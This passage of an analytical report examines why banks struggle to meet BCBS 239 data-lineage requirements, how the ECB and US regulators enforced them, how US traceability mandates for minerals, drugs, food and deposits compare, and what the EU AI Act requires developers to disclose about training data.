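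The ECB has the better argument on timing. In a crisis, a bank may have only hours to find out what it is owed, and lineage built on request would arrive late. It would also depend on system documentation that may be out of date. The EBF's proposal makes more sense for routine errors, where a few days' delay does less harm and the bank avoids maintaining lineage maps that nobody uses.

The ECB's reply about size is less convincing. A larger bank has more money and staff, but the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950. Real banks connect only some of those pairs, but this growth suggests that the cost of lineage could still rise faster than a bank's size.

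### How small gaps add up

An illustrative calculation shows why complete lineage is so much harder than mostly complete lineage. The numbers are invented and do not come from any bank. Suppose that a figure passes through 20 steps, and that the bank has recorded each step correctly with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the whole path is right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

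0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So the bank has documented 98% of the steps correctly, but a third of its 20-step paths contain at least one mistake. A five-step path, like the one in the Warsaw example, has a 90% chance of being recorded correctly throughout. To get 95% of the 20-step paths right, the bank would have to record about 99.7% of the steps correctly.

Now suppose all 20 links in the path are right at the start, but each month 1% of links change without anyone updating the record. The probability that the path is still right after a year is 0.99 raised to the power of 240 (20 links × 12 months), or about 9%.

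| Time since the last full check | Probability that the 20-step record is still right |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% |
| 3 months | 55% |
| 6 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 9% |

The assumption of independence matters because mistakes often cluster in one badly documented system, which leaves more of the other paths intact. At the extreme, if all the mistakes in the first example fell on the same paths, 98% of paths would be right instead of 67%. A wrong lineage record also does not make the figure it describes wrong, and a path with one wrong link can still be useful. After a year in the second example, only about 2.3 of the 20 links would be out of date on average, so an investigator could follow most of the route and ask staff about the rest.

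Under the ECB's narrower scope, a bank that limits its lineage to critical data elements has fewer paths to maintain and can check each one more often, but the paths are just as long. The bank has to either remove steps, for example by replacing a chain of old systems with a single one, or detect changes soon after they happen.

### The difficulty in 2026, and what AI has changed

In a January 2026 newsletter based on recent meetings with supervisors and banks, the Basel Committee wrote that lineage "remains a challenging component of BCBS 239 for banks". It blamed old systems, scattered data and lineage that keeps changing. It also said that banks struggled to find suitable products to buy, and that identifying and maintaining lineage took a lot of resources. The Committee suggested that banks could win funding for automated tools by showing that lineage cuts costs. The newsletter contains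 no ratings, so it shows that the problem persists but not whether it has shrunk since 2022.

Di Maria and colleagues, who work at the Italian bank UniCredit but write in a personal capacity, report a similar difficulty with the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements for credit risk. The data for these models should be relatively good, because regulators have set detailed quality rules for years and banks usually have established checks. Yet they still describe proving the path from source systems to final reports as "a frequent structural weakness". Data quality rules alone have evidently not produced good lineage.

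One reason they give is that nobody can manage lineage alone. A complete record needs one person who is accountable for the final risk figure, another who understands the data and its business rules, and a third who runs the software. They also warn that errors are harder to fix and audit when lineage names the systems but omits the transformation rules, which supports the ECB's demand for detail.

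Di Maria and colleagues propose measuring lineage by the share of known data errors that a bank can trace to their cause using its lineage records. In their example, a bank that logs 120 errors in a quarter and traces 96 scores 80%. This would test lineage more directly than the BCBS 239 ratings do, although a bank could raise its score by not logging difficult errors. Their method for fixing lineage is still untested, and they call for case studies at real banks. The paper shows a hypothetical model moving from non-compliance to full compliance, but the scores are assumed.

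AI tools can already do part of the work. Yin and colleagues tested 12 language models on extracting lineage from 50 scripts in use at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#. Human experts had traced 1,700 output columns by hand to provide the correct answers. Any answer that named the wrong source columns scored zero. Larger models did better, as did models that received worked examples of the reasoning. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best available, so current tools would probably score higher. But each task involved a single script, whereas a bank has to trace lineage across many scripts, systems and manual steps.

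Two benchmarks from late 2026 come closer to that situation. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can trace a data fault to its cause, such as a renamed column or a corrupted source, in 83 working environments that include finance. Across seven commercial models, an average of 18% of the correct answers lacked supporting evidence. A correct answer may be enough for someone fixing a fault, but an auditor also needs the evidence.

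*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on general data work at a simulated food delivery company with 235 tables and 7.49 billion rows. The best of 14 models solved 34.8% of the tasks. The most instructive failures were careful analyses that used the wrong quantity, pursued the wrong objective or read the wrong record. Banks face a similar risk when two fields share the name "exposure amount".

AI could help most with keeping lineage current, because it could make reading code cheaper. In the illustrative calculation, checking lineage every month instead of every year raises the lowest probability that a path is correct from 9% to 82%. AI could make monthly checks affordable for steps that exist as code, but it cannot recover an analyst's unrecorded reason for changing a balance or read a supplier's code without access to it. In January 2026, the Basel Committee described banks' adoption of AI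 for data aggregation as "still in the early stages". The tools have improved since then, but there is not yet good public evidence that they have made lineage substantially easier across whole banks.

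## Why did supervisory pressure not fix it?

Old systems and long data paths account for only part of the delay. In November 2023 the Basel Committee also said that banks had given the work too little priority and that their boards and senior managers had not taken ownership of it. Banks can give the work more priority without replacing any systems, and supervisors had been urging them to do so for years.

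### Why the organisational problems persist

The people who create data often do not suffer when it is wrong. In the Warsaw example, the clerk needs the loan balance to be right for the branch's own work. The group's risk department also needs an identifier that links the borrower to its parent company, but leaving it out causes the branch no trouble. An analyst in the risk department can add the identifier by hand every quarter, which is quicker than persuading the branch to change its system and agreeing who should pay for the change.

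The ECB found similar habits in a series of inspections that began in 2022 and covered about a third of the banks it supervises directly. According to the ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025), banks had assigned data ownership inappropriately. They also failed to correct errors at the source, so staff had to keep correcting them manually.

Some banks have dealt with this. The Basel Committee describes one that appointed data owners at every stage from data entry to report. Anyone unsure what a figure meant asked its owner, who also had to fix any errors in it. The chief executive chaired a committee that checked progress every month. The bank started with its main business areas, then moved on to smaller subsidiaries. The Basel Committee credits this arrangement with improving data management, but warns that good governance cannot by itself overcome old IT and manual processes.

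Few boards were that closely involved. The ECB's inspectors found several banks where the management board paid too little attention to data aggregation, and parts of the work had not been done as a result. Directors cannot see what is missing from a total, and they may not recognise when bad data has caused a loss. For example, if a bank lends too much to one group because its exposure report left out a subsidiary, and the group then fails, the accounts show a bad loan but not the reporting error behind it.

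In its 2024 guide, the ECB says that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses from poor data, so they often underestimate the damage or don't measure it at all. A board deciding whether to fund a data programme therefore has a precise estimate of its cost but almost no measure of its benefits. The Basel Committee also warned in 2013 that the benefits might come only in the long term. By then, the bank may have different directors. This helps explain why, as the Basel Committee found, banks often underfunded these programmes.

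Underfunding can also make bad data harder to notice. Some of the inspected banks had no plans for an independent unit to validate their data, partly because they lacked staff. Without such a unit, a board is less likely to hear that the data is bad, and so has less reason to spend money on fixing it.

A bank short of money can narrow the programme to save money and finish sooner, and leaving out a subsidiary causes no visible trouble until someone needs its figures. The ECB reviewed a sample of banks in 2024 and found that all had a data governance framework, but many frameworks did not cover the whole process from data entry to final report. Some banks had no clear criteria for deciding which subsidiaries were material. Others had criteria but left out subsidiaries that met them, or omitted important reports.

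Unrealistic timetables had a similar cause. The Basel Committee found that several banks had not fully worked out how complex and interdependent their IT projects were. Many banks in the ECB's 2024 sample had not recently made a proper comparison of their practices with BCBS 239 and their supervisors' expectations. A bank that has not listed its gaps cannot say when it will close them, and the ECB complained that banks repeatedly failed to give credible end dates. Giving an optimistic date has no immediate downside for a manager, and it may satisfy the supervisor until the next review.

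To show what bad data costs, the ECB's guide asks banks to keep a register of data problems, with numerical estimates of the effect of each serious error. It also asks them to add a safety margin to their own capital calculations where poor data may hide risk, and to make one or two members of the management board responsible for implementing the data governance framework. The register would give the board figures to compare with the price of repairs, although the department that estimates the damage may also be the one that caused it.

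### Banks that thought they had finished

In the 2022 assessment, banks tended to rate their own compliance higher than their supervisors did. The Basel Committee reported that certain banks considered themselves "fully compliant" and that some had done so several assessments earlier. Yet those banks still had systemic problems with data quality and were running multi-year programmes to fix them.

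Most of these banks said they read the principles as covering less than the data problems they were trying to fix. This was a fair reading, because the 2013 text is about risk data and risk reports, and a bank could meet those requirements while still struggling with, for example, the data for its financial accounts. The Committee now recommends a wider scope that includes financial and supervisory reporting.

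However, the narrow reading is hard to defend when the problems are systemic. Risk reports and financial accounts often draw on the same source systems, so an error in a customer record can affect both. A bank that considers itself compliant also has less reason to keep paying for a BCBS 239 programme.

Euro-area banks judged themselves less favourably in a 2024 exercise. Each year the ECB sends the boards of large banks measures of their data quality and a questionnaire on data governance, and the board must formally sign the response. The ECB reported that the 105 banks that took part in 2024 did not yet see themselves as fully meeting supervisors' expectations. Having to sign may have made boards more candid, but the comparison can't prove this because the two exercises covered different banks and asked different questions.

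### What supervisors did about it

In its 2023 report, the Basel Committee found that supervisors used their heavier measures "only very rarely", despite the lack of progress at several banks. These measures included requiring a bank to hold more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), stopping it from paying dividends and restricting its business. Supervisors more commonly sent follow-up letters about their findings or required a bank to commission an independent review.

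The Committee urged supervisors to consider more forceful measures for serious, long-standing weaknesses. It had given similar advice five years earlier, when its 2018 review encouraged national supervisors to use capital add-ons and business restrictions, according to *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239*. Bankers told Risk.net at the time that regulators were talking about add-ons, but none reported receiving one.

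Publicity was not much of a threat either, since investors and customers could not tell from the anonymous ratings which banks had poor data.

A bank might prefer to delay a data programme. Suppose, as an invented example, that the programme would cost €300 million and the bank could earn 8% a year on that money elsewhere. Each year of delay would then be worth €24 million. The supervisor could respond with a capital add-on of 0.25% of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). If those came to €200 billion, the bank would need another €500 million of capital. At 8% a year, that capital would cost €40 million annually.

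| How long the bank expects an add-on to last | Cost of the add-on | Chance of an add-on at which a year's delay stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €40 million | 60% |
| 2 years | €80 million | 30% |
| 3 years | €120 million | 20% |

If supervisors very rarely impose add-ons, a bank will probably put the chance well below 20%. The example leaves out what better data would save the bank and any damage to directors' careers, so it overstates the case for delay. It still shows that a severe penalty may change little if banks do not expect it.

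Supervisors sometimes had more immediate leverage when a bank needed their approval for something else. An executive at one bank told Risk.net that Finma, the Swiss regulator, had said it would check any new model affecting the bank's capital for compliance with BCBS 239. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve rejected Deutsche Bank's capital plan in its annual stress test, partly because of "material weaknesses" in data capabilities and controls. A former regulator said those weaknesses were central to what BCBS 239 covers, but the Fed would not say whether it had taken the principles into account.

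Even when a supervisor demanded repairs, a bank could respond too narrowly. Ambreesh Khanna of Oracle told Risk.net that US banks were patching the faults the Fed had listed but leaving the underlying cause, the lack of a single store for risk and finance data. Oracle sells software to banks, so he had an interest in recommending a larger project. But the ECB has since found the same weakness in banks that repeatedly correct data by hand.

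### The ECB's escalation

In June 2019 Enria, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to every large bank under its supervision. In the letter, *Supervisory expectations on risk data aggregation capabilities and risk reporting practices* (Enria, 2019), he told them that more than half of banks had severe deficiencies in IT infrastructure and data aggregation. He called for "substantial and timely improvements" and said supervisors would check for them in the coming months, but he mentioned no penalty.

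Five years later the ECB judged progress "generally insufficient". In its 2023 review of banks, data aggregation and reporting scored worst of any part of internal governance. In the May 2024 guide, the ECB therefore warned that missing a deadline or misreporting key risk figures could have consequences including sanctions and capital add-ons. It also warned that it might reassess whether the responsible board members were fit for their posts and, in severe cases, remove them. This would affect directors personally, unlike a fine on the bank, which falls mainly on shareholders.

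In December 2024 the ECB's Supervisory Board approved a strategy covering all the banks it supervises directly. Each bank with shortcomings must follow a clear timetable with interim milestones. If it falls behind, the ECB can make its demands legally binding and impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until the bank complies. Supervisors began with board accountability and are moving on to data quality and IT.

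The first results were poor. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*, which summarise its yearly assessment of 105 banks, describe progress on data aggregation as "slow and insufficient". Boards were still not prioritising it, and many repair programmes were too weak or lacked ambition. One in five of the new measures the ECB imposed on governance and risk management concerned data aggregation. According to the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), the average score for data aggregation had not improved since the year before.

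The ECB (2026) is slightly more positive in its annual report on supervision for 2025. It describes "gradual progress" over three years, with senior managers now responsible for data aggregation and banks fixing many of the faults found in earlier inspections. It adds that banks still have work to do on data governance, architecture and IT. These accounts are compatible if boards have begun to take charge but the systems have not yet changed.

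The ECB is still pressing banks to fix data aggregation. In January 2026 it said that supervisors would make sure banks met their deadlines, and in November it published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026).

Supervisors have been slow to impose the penalties they threatened. In 2025 the ECB imposed six financial penalties, worth about €8.8 million in total, and described none of them as being for poor data aggregation. Four were for breaching ECB decisions on banks' internal models for credit risk, and one was for failing to meet requirements on climate risk. The sixth came closest, because the bank had reported miscalculated risk-weighted assets for market risk. Excluding the climate penalty, the fines averaged €1.7 million, while the bank in the invented example gained €24 million from each year of delay.

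The ECB has been much firmer about climate risk, as its annual report and its priorities for 2026–28 show:

| | Climate and nature-related risk | Risk data aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | In 2022, almost 80% of banks had only basic practices or none | In the review begun in 2016, none of 25 banks had fully implemented BCBS 239 |
| Deadline | Interim deadlines in 2023, final deadline at the end of 2024 | January 2016 for the first G-SIBs; separate timetables for each bank under the 2024 strategy |
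| Threat of periodic penalties | The ECB wrote it into 31 binding decisions in 2023 and 2024 | The ECB can use it if a bank falls behind |
| Penalties in 2025 | €187,650 for one bank | None described as such |
| Outcome | In the vast majority of cases, banks met the binding requirements before the deadline | "Slow and insufficient" progress |

The comparison suggests that banks respond quickly when a legally binding decision sets a deadline and a penalty for missing it. But to meet the climate requirements, banks mostly had to create new procedures, such as exposure assessments and stress tests, while for data aggregation many have to replace or connect old systems that they use every day. The ECB's standard may also have been lower for climate risk, where it asked for sound basic practices rather than full compliance with eleven principles.

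### Citigroup

US regulators took much heavier action against Citigroup. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined its main subsidiary, Citibank, $400 million over long-standing weaknesses in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC ordered the bank to correct them and to seek OCC approval before any significant acquisition. The Federal Reserve issued a similar order to the parent company.

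In July 2024, almost four years later, both regulators decided the bank had made too little progress, particularly on data quality. The OCC fined it another $75 million and the Fed about $61 million. The OCC also amended its order to require the bank to show it was putting enough resources into the work. In December 2025 the OCC withdrew that amendment but left the 2020 order in place.

The fines went to the US Treasury, so they did not pay for any repairs. They could get the attention of Citigroup's board, and the orders legally required the bank to keep working on the problem. It is hard to tell how much the data improved as a result, because the bank's ratings are confidential, and no one can know how Citigroup would have done without the orders. But if weak enforcement were the whole explanation for the banks' slow progress, a $400 million fine and a binding order should have produced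 faster results.

The case is also the closest example here of a penalty for poor data aggregation itself, though the regulators were punishing wider failures of risk management and control as well.

### Weak enforcement or a hard task?

Weak enforcement best explains why banks left the easier work undone. A bank does not need new IT to compare its practices with BCBS 239, set criteria for material subsidiaries or make a board member responsible for data. More than eight years after the first deadline, the ECB was still finding banks that had not done such things. The quick response on climate risk suggests that binding deadlines could have got much of this done years earlier. Some bankers agreed that penalties were necessary, including the Swiss bank executive, who told Risk.net that "there needs to be a penalty" if a bank could not rely on the figures behind its decisions.

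The difficulty of the task better explains the slow progress on systems, at Citigroup and elsewhere. The ECB accepts that repairs are often costly, risky and slow. Stacy Coleman, who represented the Federal Reserve in the group that drafted BCBS 239, told Risk.net that she had questioned the three-year deadline and thought five years more realistic. Most banks have needed even longer. But two banks were fully compliant in June 2022, so the task was possible for at least some large banks.

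A vague standard made things worse, mainly because it let banks and supervisors disagree about whether the work was finished. Risk.net reported that there were no absolute criteria for compliance, and supervisors' expectations kept rising. The Swiss executive said of the supervisors, "I don't think they have a clue". A bank that expects the requirements to change has a reason to delay expensive choices.

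However, vague requirements cannot explain why some banks failed to give credible end dates for their own plans. The ECB's 2024 guide made the requirements much more specific, yet the average score did not rise the following year. One year is too short for a firm conclusion, particularly as large IT projects take several. The guide also leaves some room for interpretation, since the ECB asks each board to decide for itself what following the principles means.

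Full compliance may also not be worth what it costs. The ECB complains that banks concentrate on the expense and difficulty of the work and neglect its benefits. But the studies it cites as examples of those benefits come from McKinsey and Deloitte, which sell banks advice on this kind of project. Some independent evidence suggests that the benefits are real. A Finma report on the 2023 banking turmoil, cited by the ECB, suggests that weak data aggregation often deprives managers of timely and accurate information at crucial moments. A managing director at a large audit firm told Risk.net about "a couple of situations" in which accurate data would have materially changed the assessment of whether a bank could survive a crisis.

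These examples support fixing serious errors in important figures, but they do not show that raising the rating on every principle from 3 to 4 is worthwhile. The last improvements may well cost the bank more than they save it. Society may still gain from them, because the failure of a G-SIB would hurt many people outside the bank. Supervisors would have a stronger case for insisting on full compliance if banks recorded what bad data costs them, as the ECB now asks.

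## Do other tracing mandates have the same trouble?

BCBS 239 is one standard in one industry, so the banks' slow progress could have causes specific to banking. Four US tracing mandates, covering certain metals, prescription drugs, high-risk foods and insured bank deposits, allow a rough check. All four have run into trouble, in some cases because companies cannot find the required information and in others because regulators keep postponing the deadline.

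### Conflict minerals

Some armed groups in and around the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo fund themselves by selling or taxing minerals. In 2010 the US Congress therefore required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to investigate the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. A company first tries to find out which country the minerals came from, often by surveying its suppliers. If they may have come from the Congo or a neighbouring country, the company must carry out due diligence, a closer investigation of their source and who handled them on the way. It then files a report with the SEC.

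A phone maker may be many purchases away from the mine, and smelters can mix ore from several places into metal that looks the same wherever it came from. *Conflict Minerals*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office of filings made in 2023, reports that smuggling also makes tracing harder, especially for gold.

| Year of filing | Companies that carried out due diligence but could not determine the origin |
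|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2020 | 44% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 62% |

The fall to 44% in 2020 may partly reflect how companies worded their filings, rather than progress they later lost. The GAO found that another 18% that year did not clearly report what they had concluded, and only 38% reported that their minerals might have come from the region. In 2023, 62% could not determine the source, so again no more than 38% had an answer. The GAO puts the margin of error for the estimates up to 2022 at as much as 10 percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little.

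These percentages leave out companies that stopped after the first inquiry. In 2015, 79% of filers went on to due diligence, so the 67% that could not confirm a source were about 53% of all filers. The equivalent share of filers in 2020 was about a third. GAO (2016) estimated that 97% of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2015 could not tell whether their minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, which was the question that mattered most to Congress.

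Yet about 99% of the companies that filed in 2022 said they had made the required first inquiry, Mondaq reported. A company can comply by describing its search, even if the search fails. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the law doesn't penalise a company for discovering that its purchases supported armed groups. The company only has to report the discovery.

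The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising in 2023. SEC officials suggested that mergers or changes in business practices might explain the fall. Some people in the industry told the GAO that certain companies thought the SEC was unlikely to punish them for breaking the rule.

Companies still had to file conflict minerals disclosures by June 1, 2026, but the SEC continued to relax enforcement of some due diligence provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). The relief applies to the harder part of the work. In a letter to President Trump the day after the deadline, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) quoted an analysis that found the filings contained too little supply chain information for the law to work as intended. The analysis attributed this to the original law, the SEC's rules and the companies'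 efforts.

### Prescription drugs

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 has a big technical advantage over the minerals rule because each package of medicine carries a standard identifier. According to Freyr Solutions, which sells compliance services, a barcode on the package holds the product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date.

At each handover, the seller must send the buyer an electronic record of the transaction and an accompanying statement. According to *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, by the drug wholesaler Morris & Dickson, pharmacies must also be able to verify suspect products electronically, answer verification requests from trading partners and trace individual packages. If a bottle arrives without a matching record, the pharmacy can read its serial number but cannot connect the bottle to a sale.

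The electronic requirements were originally due to take effect in November 2023, ten years after Congress passed the law. In August 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would hold off enforcing them for a year. It then granted further exemptions, with different end dates for different businesses:

| Business | End of exemption | Delay from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | May 27, 2025 | 18 months |
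| Wholesale distributors | August 27, 2025 | 21 months |
| Larger pharmacies | November 27, 2025 | 2 years |
| Small pharmacies | November 27, 2027 | 4 years |

For the first three groups, the exemption covered only businesses that had documented their efforts to connect with their immediate trading partners but still had trouble exchanging data. The FDA also wanted to protect patients' access to medicines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Another DSCSA enforcement delay*. Strict enforcement could have kept genuine medicine off the shelf because a record was missing. Eligible businesses did not have to tell the FDA they were using the exemption, so the dates do not show how many were ready.

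Small pharmacies have had three postponements. In 2024 the FDA moved their deadline to November 2026, and in August 2026 it extended the deadline by another year. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that these pharmacies have fewer resources to build or adopt the systems they need, and that the FDA wants time to finish an assessment of them, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. A pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it has at most 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified pharmacy technicians.

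The identifier gave companies a standard way to name a package, but they still had to connect their systems. A wholesaler with perfect software cannot pass on a record that the manufacturer didn't send, and a pharmacy at the end of the chain depends on every company before it.

### Food

The food rule has taken even longer. Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in 2010, giving the FDA until January 2013 to propose record-keeping requirements for high-risk foods. The FDA missed that deadline. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued, and a federal court ordered the agency to propose the requirements by September 2020, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*.

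The FDA's food traceability rule applies to businesses that manufacture, process, pack or hold foods on the agency's list. They must keep records at defined points such as harvesting, cooling, packing, shipping and receiving. NC State Extension's *FDA FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule* (2026) lists lot codes among the details to record, and the FDA can demand the records within 24 hours. Businesses assign the lot codes themselves. If a distributor passes on lettuce without its code, an investigator may be unable to trace it from the shop that sold it back to the field.

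Businesses were supposed to comply by January 20, 2026. In March 2025 the FDA said it intended to extend that deadline by 30 months, and Congress later barred it from enforcing the rule before July 20, 2028, about 18 years after passing the law.

The FDA said it was concerned about how much time businesses would need. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Food Traceability Rule* adds that the extension was meant to help them coordinate across the supply chain. It also cites a 2024 report on discussions with the industry, which indicated that some businesses might be unprepared for the rule or unaware of it. Since the FDA has yet to enforce the rule, nobody knows how well it works. The delay is evidence that coordination was hard, but the FDA's own late start caused much of the delay.

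### Insured deposits

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays each customer up to $250,000 per ownership category, such as single, joint and company accounts. Its rule for banks with at least two million deposit accounts is meant to speed up the calculation of what each customer is owed. Thirty-eight banks met the threshold in mid-2016, according to the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Timely Deposit Insurance Determination*. The first certifications of compliance were due in April 2020, though a 2019 amendment let banks take another year.

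For example, a plumber might have $200,000 in personal savings and $100,000 in an account for her one-person business. Both accounts belong in the single-owner category, so insurance covers $250,000 of the $300,000. If one wrong code in the bank's system marks the business as a company, the system applies a second limit and reports the full $300,000 as insured, which is $50,000 too much.

The FDIC's *Compliance Review Manual* (2019) describes how reviewers look for such mistakes. They start with the bank's processes and controls, mostly from a distance, and then test the data on site:

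- They ask how long the bank needs to produce its files, and compare its estimate with the time it actually takes. They also look for anything that might stop the bank from releasing an initial insured amount within 24 hours of failure.
- They check whether the deposit totals in the files agree with the bank's accounts and regulatory reports.
- They verify that each customer has the same identifier in every file, that the ownership categories are right and that the insurance calculation is accurate. For some accounts they go back to the signature card or trust agreement.
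- They examine the "pending file", where the bank puts accounts whose insurance it cannot yet calculate. They ask what share of all accounts is in it, and why.

Some of the information is outside the bank. A broker may hold one large account on behalf of hundreds of customers, whose names the bank does not have. The rule allows this, but if customers use the account for payments, the broker should send their names and balances within 24 hours of the bank's failure. FDIC staff test the arrangement with a mock file.

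After the first test, the FDIC normally tests a bank's system no more than once every three years. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the bank must also test the system itself every year, and its chief executive or chief operating officer must sign a certificate of compliance. The 2019 version, which LegalFix reproduces, also required the bank to report the number and value of accounts for which its system could not calculate coverage.

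The FDIC does not publish what the tests find. Each bank receives a confidential report with the FDIC's conclusions on accuracy, the bank's promised corrections and an estimate of how long a payout calculation would take. Outsiders can see only the exceptions that the FDIC has granted, which point to some familiar problems:

- In June 2020 the FDIC gave banks more time for accounts that needed data cleanup, system updates or contact with customers.
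- In August 2020 it allowed up to 18 months to fix one-person businesses that systems had put in the wrong category, as Justia's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation August 4, 2020* (2020) records.
- In September 2021 the FDIC gave two banks more time for deposits recorded on loan systems. These can arise when a customer overpays a debt and the bank owes the difference.
- In December 2021 it did the same for two banks' official items, such as cashier's cheques, according to InsuranceNewsNet (2021).

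These exceptions show that some banks were not fully ready on time, but not how many accounts were affected or whether the banks that asked for relief had worse records than the others. They are narrower than most of the delays under BCBS 239 because each covers a particular kind of account for a limited time.

### Comparing the designs

| | Conflict minerals | Drugs | Food | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
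| Does the data cross company boundaries? | Yes, at every stage from mine to product | Yes, from manufacturer to pharmacy | Yes, from farm to shop | Mostly no, except for accounts held through brokers and other agents |
| Is there a standard identifier? | No common one for the metal | Yes, on each package | Lot codes, which businesses assign themselves | Yes, for each customer within a bank |
| What does the regulator check? | The company's description of its search | Mainly readiness so far; trading partners can verify packages | Nothing yet; later, records on 24 hours' notice | The calculation and the records behind it |
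| What happens if tracing fails? | The company reports that it could not find the origin | The FDA has repeatedly granted more time | No enforcement before July 2028 | The bank commits to corrections, or asks for a temporary exception |
| Position in 2026 | In force, with some enforcement relaxed | Small pharmacies exempt until November 2027 | Not enforced | In force, with test results confidential |

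The deposit rule appears to have gone best. Banks had to comply within about four years of its taking effect, and the FDIC tests the result, but the test results are secret, so the rule's success can't be confirmed. The rule also has nearly all the favourable features: most of the data stays inside one company, each customer has an identifier, and the regulator recalculates a figure that has a right answer.

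Company boundaries look like the most important obstacle. Data crosses them under the other three mandates, and the FDA cited difficulties between companies as a reason for delay in both drugs and food. The deposit rule offers some further evidence. In 2024 the FDIC proposed stricter record-keeping for accounts that agents hold for customers who use them for payments, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. So even under this rule, the regulator saw a weakness where the bank relied on someone else's data.

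But keeping data inside one company is not enough, since most of the data under BCBS 239 also stays inside the bank. The difference may be how narrow the task is. For deposits, a bank has to apply published insurance rules to a known list of accounts. Under BCBS 239, it has to combine every material risk across its subsidiaries and be ready for questions that nobody has asked before. A narrow task is easier for the bank to complete and for a regulator to check.

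The evidence that identifiers help is weaker. Drugs, unlike food, have a standard identifier, and the drug rule is further along. But the drug law also had a clearer timetable, and the FDA proposed the food rule years late. Identifiers probably help, but the small pharmacies show that much work can remain after every package has a number.

The SEC's conflict minerals rule provides the best evidence on testing. 99% of filers made an inquiry, but the companies that investigated further had a poor record of finding the origin. A regulator reading descriptions can therefore see high compliance where there is little actual tracing. This doesn't prove that testing the results would improve tracing, since no test can recover the origin of smuggled gold after a refiner has melted it.

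Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters. Even if each of the first four rows in the table had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, and the cases cover at most four of them. The features also tend to occur together. A regulator may choose to test results because the data is easy to reach, and then the testing would be a sign of an easier task, not the cause of better performance. The mandates also differ in ways the table leaves out. For example, gold tracing has to contend with smugglers who hide where the gold came from.

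The FDIC could publish, without naming any bank, the typical share of accounts in the pending file and the time banks took to produce their files. Outsiders could then see whether a narrow, tested mandate works better. The Basel Committee set a precedent by publishing anonymous ratings.

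## What do AI laws require on training data?

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require AI developers to describe their training data, but neither requires a record that traces an individual text or image from its source into a finished model. In this respect, they are closer to the US conflict minerals rule, which requires companies to report on their search for the minerals' origin, than to BCBS 239 as the ECB now interprets it.

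### The AI Act's separate duties

Article 53 of the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These developers must publish a summary of their training data, write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Article 10 sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan.

The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 53*, the developer must keep this documentation up to date and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned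 and filtered it. No other document under Article 53 has to include as much detail about the data, but the public has no right to see the technical documentation. Developers have some latitude in what they include, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* calls for this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

Companies that build products on the model get a separate set of documents. These should explain what the model can and cannot do, and help the companies meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may protect their trade secrets when writing these documents.

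EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The copyright policy must explain how the developer respects those opt-outs. This requirement applies wherever the training took place, as long as the developer puts the model on the EU market (Steptoe, 2024).

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some Article 53 duties, but they must still publish the summary.

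### The template for the public summary

Developers have to write the summary on a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers all data used at any stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not anyone owns rights in the data. It excludes documents that a finished model only retrieves while answering a question.

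| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its name and contact details, the model versions, their EU release dates and any general-purpose model it modified |
| Types and sizes of data | Whether it used text, images, audio or video, the size range and kinds of content for each, the languages, and the month when it last collected data |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest |
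| Licensed datasets | Whether it signed commercial licences with rights holders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled websites | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), the dates, the kinds of site and the main domain names |
| User data | Whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
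| Synthetic data | Whether it trained on the output of AI models, and which ones |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as digitised books or examples written by hired workers |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size ranges give little information. For text, the developer ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

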